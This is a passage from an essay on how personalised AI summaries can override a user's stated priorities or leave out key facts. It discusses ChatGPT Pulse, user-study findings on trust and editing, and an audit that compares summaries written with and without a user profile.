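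But a summary without a profile still follows the model's default ranking, which often matches experts' priorities poorly. ChatGPT's switch also removes too much for Dana. If she had saved an instruction to lead with costs, the switch would remove it along with the inferences about her. A more useful switch would turn off only the inferences.

### What happened to ChatGPT Pulse

OpenAI tried combining inference and correction in ChatGPT Pulse, its daily briefing. *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (September 2025) announced it for Pro subscribers. OpenAI argued that a chatbot is limited by "what you know to ask for", which is also Dana's problem with the deadline.

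Pulse sometimes found things people wouldn't have asked for. One student tester had been discussing holiday dates in Taiwan and received advice about when train tickets went on sale. The student found this very helpful and said they would never have looked for it.

A Pulse briefing could also end with a request for guidance, which showed proposed topics for the next day and a button for changing them. OpenAI reports that many student testers began to find Pulse useful once they told it what they wanted to see, and that the company added more ways to give feedback as a result. Inference alone apparently wasn't enough for many of these testers, even though Pulse was designed to anticipate what people want.

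In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it was replacing Pulse with scheduled tasks (Engadget, *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks*, 2026). In its notice, OpenAI said it had learned that such features are most useful when they are "personalized, action-oriented, and steerable by the user".

A scheduled task usually starts from a written instruction, which the user can read, edit or pause. That instruction is easier to check than a list of topics that ChatGPT chose overnight. But scheduled tasks still rely heavily on inference. For a daily briefing, OpenAI suggests that users ask for ideas based on their past chats and emails. Someone who does this has stated that they want a briefing and left ChatGPT to infer what should be in it.

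Some tasks start without a request from the user. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, connecting a financial account may create a weekly finances update, which the user can pause or delete only after it has been created.

The story fits the idea that people want to steer such summaries, but it is limited evidence because it comes from the company that made the product. OpenAI doesn't say how many students changed their minds, and it published the testers' favourite results. The notice mentions strong engagement with tasks, but people can use a feature often without benefiting from it. Other reasons may also have contributed to the decision to retire Pulse, which OpenAI had hoped to offer to everyone but was still limiting to Pro subscribers at the time.

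### When a label makes readers less confident

Telling readers that a selection is personalised can make them doubt it. In *When Personalization Backfires*, Zhong and Deng (2026) showed 200 people identical reviews, described either as an overall summary or as filtered by preference. People who saw the "filtered" version were less confident in their decisions. Zhong and Deng attribute this to scepticism about whether the information was complete and what the system intended.

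Some loss of confidence is reasonable, though a company might consider it a drawback of being open. Filtered reviews are weaker evidence about a product as a whole, just as a summary that favours signs of pneumonia is weaker evidence that a patient has it.

People who don't know about the filtering can be too confident. In *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence*, Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner had people learn from material an algorithm had selected. PsyPost's *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds* reports that participants felt sure of their answers even about categories they had never seen, because they assumed their limited sample was representative. The task was artificial, so the effect may be weaker with real news or reviews.

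Caution helps only when it is directed at the right thing. Dana should be less sure that she has seen everything important, but she has no reason to doubt a correct figure for fees. Zhong and Deng measured confidence, not the quality of decisions, so their experiment can't separate these two kinds of doubt. Researchers could separate them by removing important reviews for only some participants, then checking whether confidence falls mainly in that group and whether those people look for more information.

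For now, the drop seems more like proper caution than a drawback, since the label gave people good reason to think something might be missing. A specific label such as "ethical holdings moved up" could reduce misplaced doubt because it refers only to the order, whereas "Personalised for you" casts doubt on the whole summary.

Other kinds of disclosure can increase trust. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), people's trust in research abstracts was neutral when they didn't know how much AI had contributed and positive when they did.

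### Whether readers will make corrections

Readers may become more cautious but not act on it. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that showed which claims in an AI answer lacked support and which claims from the source papers the answer had omitted. Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA edited one AI-written draft with this interface and another with an interface that had ordinary source links.

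| Measure | Ordinary source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (out of 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Share of the draft left unchanged | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The participants trusted the AI less but didn't edit its drafts more. Some may have checked a passage and correctly left it alone, so the amount of editing is an imperfect measure of how carefully they checked. But the participants also found the interface cluttered, and the researchers conclude that participants kept relying on the AI to avoid demanding work. Readers who ask for a summary to save time will probably be even less willing to check it.

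People rarely manage their profiles either. In Dash and colleagues' data, only 25 of the 80 ChatGPT users had ever asked it to remember, change or forget something. Zaman and Hoque point out that ChatGPT created a high share of memories automatically, although OpenAI tells users in its help pages that they are "in control" of what ChatGPT remembers. Users can delete a memory later, but most will probably keep whatever the system saves by default.

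An assistant could save Dana effort by asking her only when its inference disagrees with her request. That happened in 26 of the 100 summaries in the earlier example, and her request was wrong in 8 of those. If she answered all 26 questions correctly, she would prevent 8 mistakes, or about one for every three questions. Another 2 mistakes would remain because the request and the inference agreed but were both wrong.

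Asking the reader to check an inference is worth her time for a pension report, but perhaps not for a daily list of newsletters. For minor matters, the assistant should follow her request and mention the inference in a line she can ignore.

Asking Dana about disagreements between the two sets of weights doesn't help with the deadline, which ranks last in both. If the assistant proposes "fees, returns, ethical holdings", Dana may approve the list because every item looks right, without noticing that the deadline is missing. Some participants in Balepur and colleagues' study made a related mistake when they took a missing highlight to mean that the content didn't exist.

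A list of what the summary leaves out would give her a better chance. An entry such as "Also in the report: a deadline for keeping a guarantee" takes only a few words. But a summary of a long report would leave out too much to list, so the assistant would again have to judge which omissions matter.

### Comparing summaries with and without the profile

An audit can measure what a profile does to a summary without relying on the assistant's own explanation. The auditor has the same model summarise the same document twice, once with the profile and once without, and keeps everything else the same. Suppose that Dana's request produces the order F, R, E, D without her profile and E, R, F, D with it. Using the same chances of close reading as before, the audit gives these results:

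| Item | Without the profile | With the profile | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Returns | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ethical holdings | 0.3 | 1.0 | +0.7 |
| Deadline | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The comparison shows that the profile moved fees from first to third, against Dana's request. The assistant could run this comparison automatically and tell her the result in one sentence, so she wouldn't have to read two summaries.

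One comparison isn't enough, because a model's output can vary by chance. Suppose the profile had no effect and the model put either fees or ethical holdings first at random. A single pair of summaries would still have fees first without the profile and ethical holdings first with it 25% of the time. Five pairs would all show this pattern only about 0.1% of the time.

The audit should also remove only the inferences and keep Dana's stated request. If she runs it herself with ChatGPT's unpersonalised chat, she should type her request in both chats, because the unpersonalised chat would leave out an instruction she had saved. Otherwise, she would be measuring the effect of her own instruction along with that of the inferences.

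The auditor then has to judge whether each change is good. *ConMem* (2026) compares answers with and without a stored memory and classifies the effects as useful, unnecessary, neutral or risky. The "risk" group includes conflicting and over-generalised uses of a memory, so demoting fees would probably belong there. Moving ethical holdings ahead of the deadline would be harder to classify, since Dana mentioned neither.

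The audit is worth running on several documents. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that answers to related questions were more alike when models used memory. One summary that leads with ethical holdings may be reasonable, but if every financial summary does, the profile probably has too much influence. Repeating the audit over time would show whether that influence is growing. But if earlier summaries have changed what Dana asks for, both versions will follow the changed request, and the audit won't reveal the change.

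Comparing the summaries written with and without the profile doesn't reveal what both neglect, either. The deadline's measured change is zero because it comes last in both, so the auditor also has to compare the summaries with the report.

Asking another AI model whether anything is missing is unlikely to be enough. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested this on AI-written clinical notes, and neither rewording the question nor combining several judgements made the models reliable. Listing the facts in the source and checking the note for each one separately worked better, but it could still miss an omission if the note repeated the information elsewhere.

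*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) proposes changing a fact in the source and measuring how likely the model then is to write the same summary. Suppose the auditor changes Dana's deadline from 30 June to 30 September. A summary that gives the June date should become much less likely, while one that never mentions the deadline should be affected less.

These checks can show that the deadline is missing or buried, but not how much it matters to Dana. To find that out, someone still has to tell her about the deadline and ask whether she has a guarantee she could lose.
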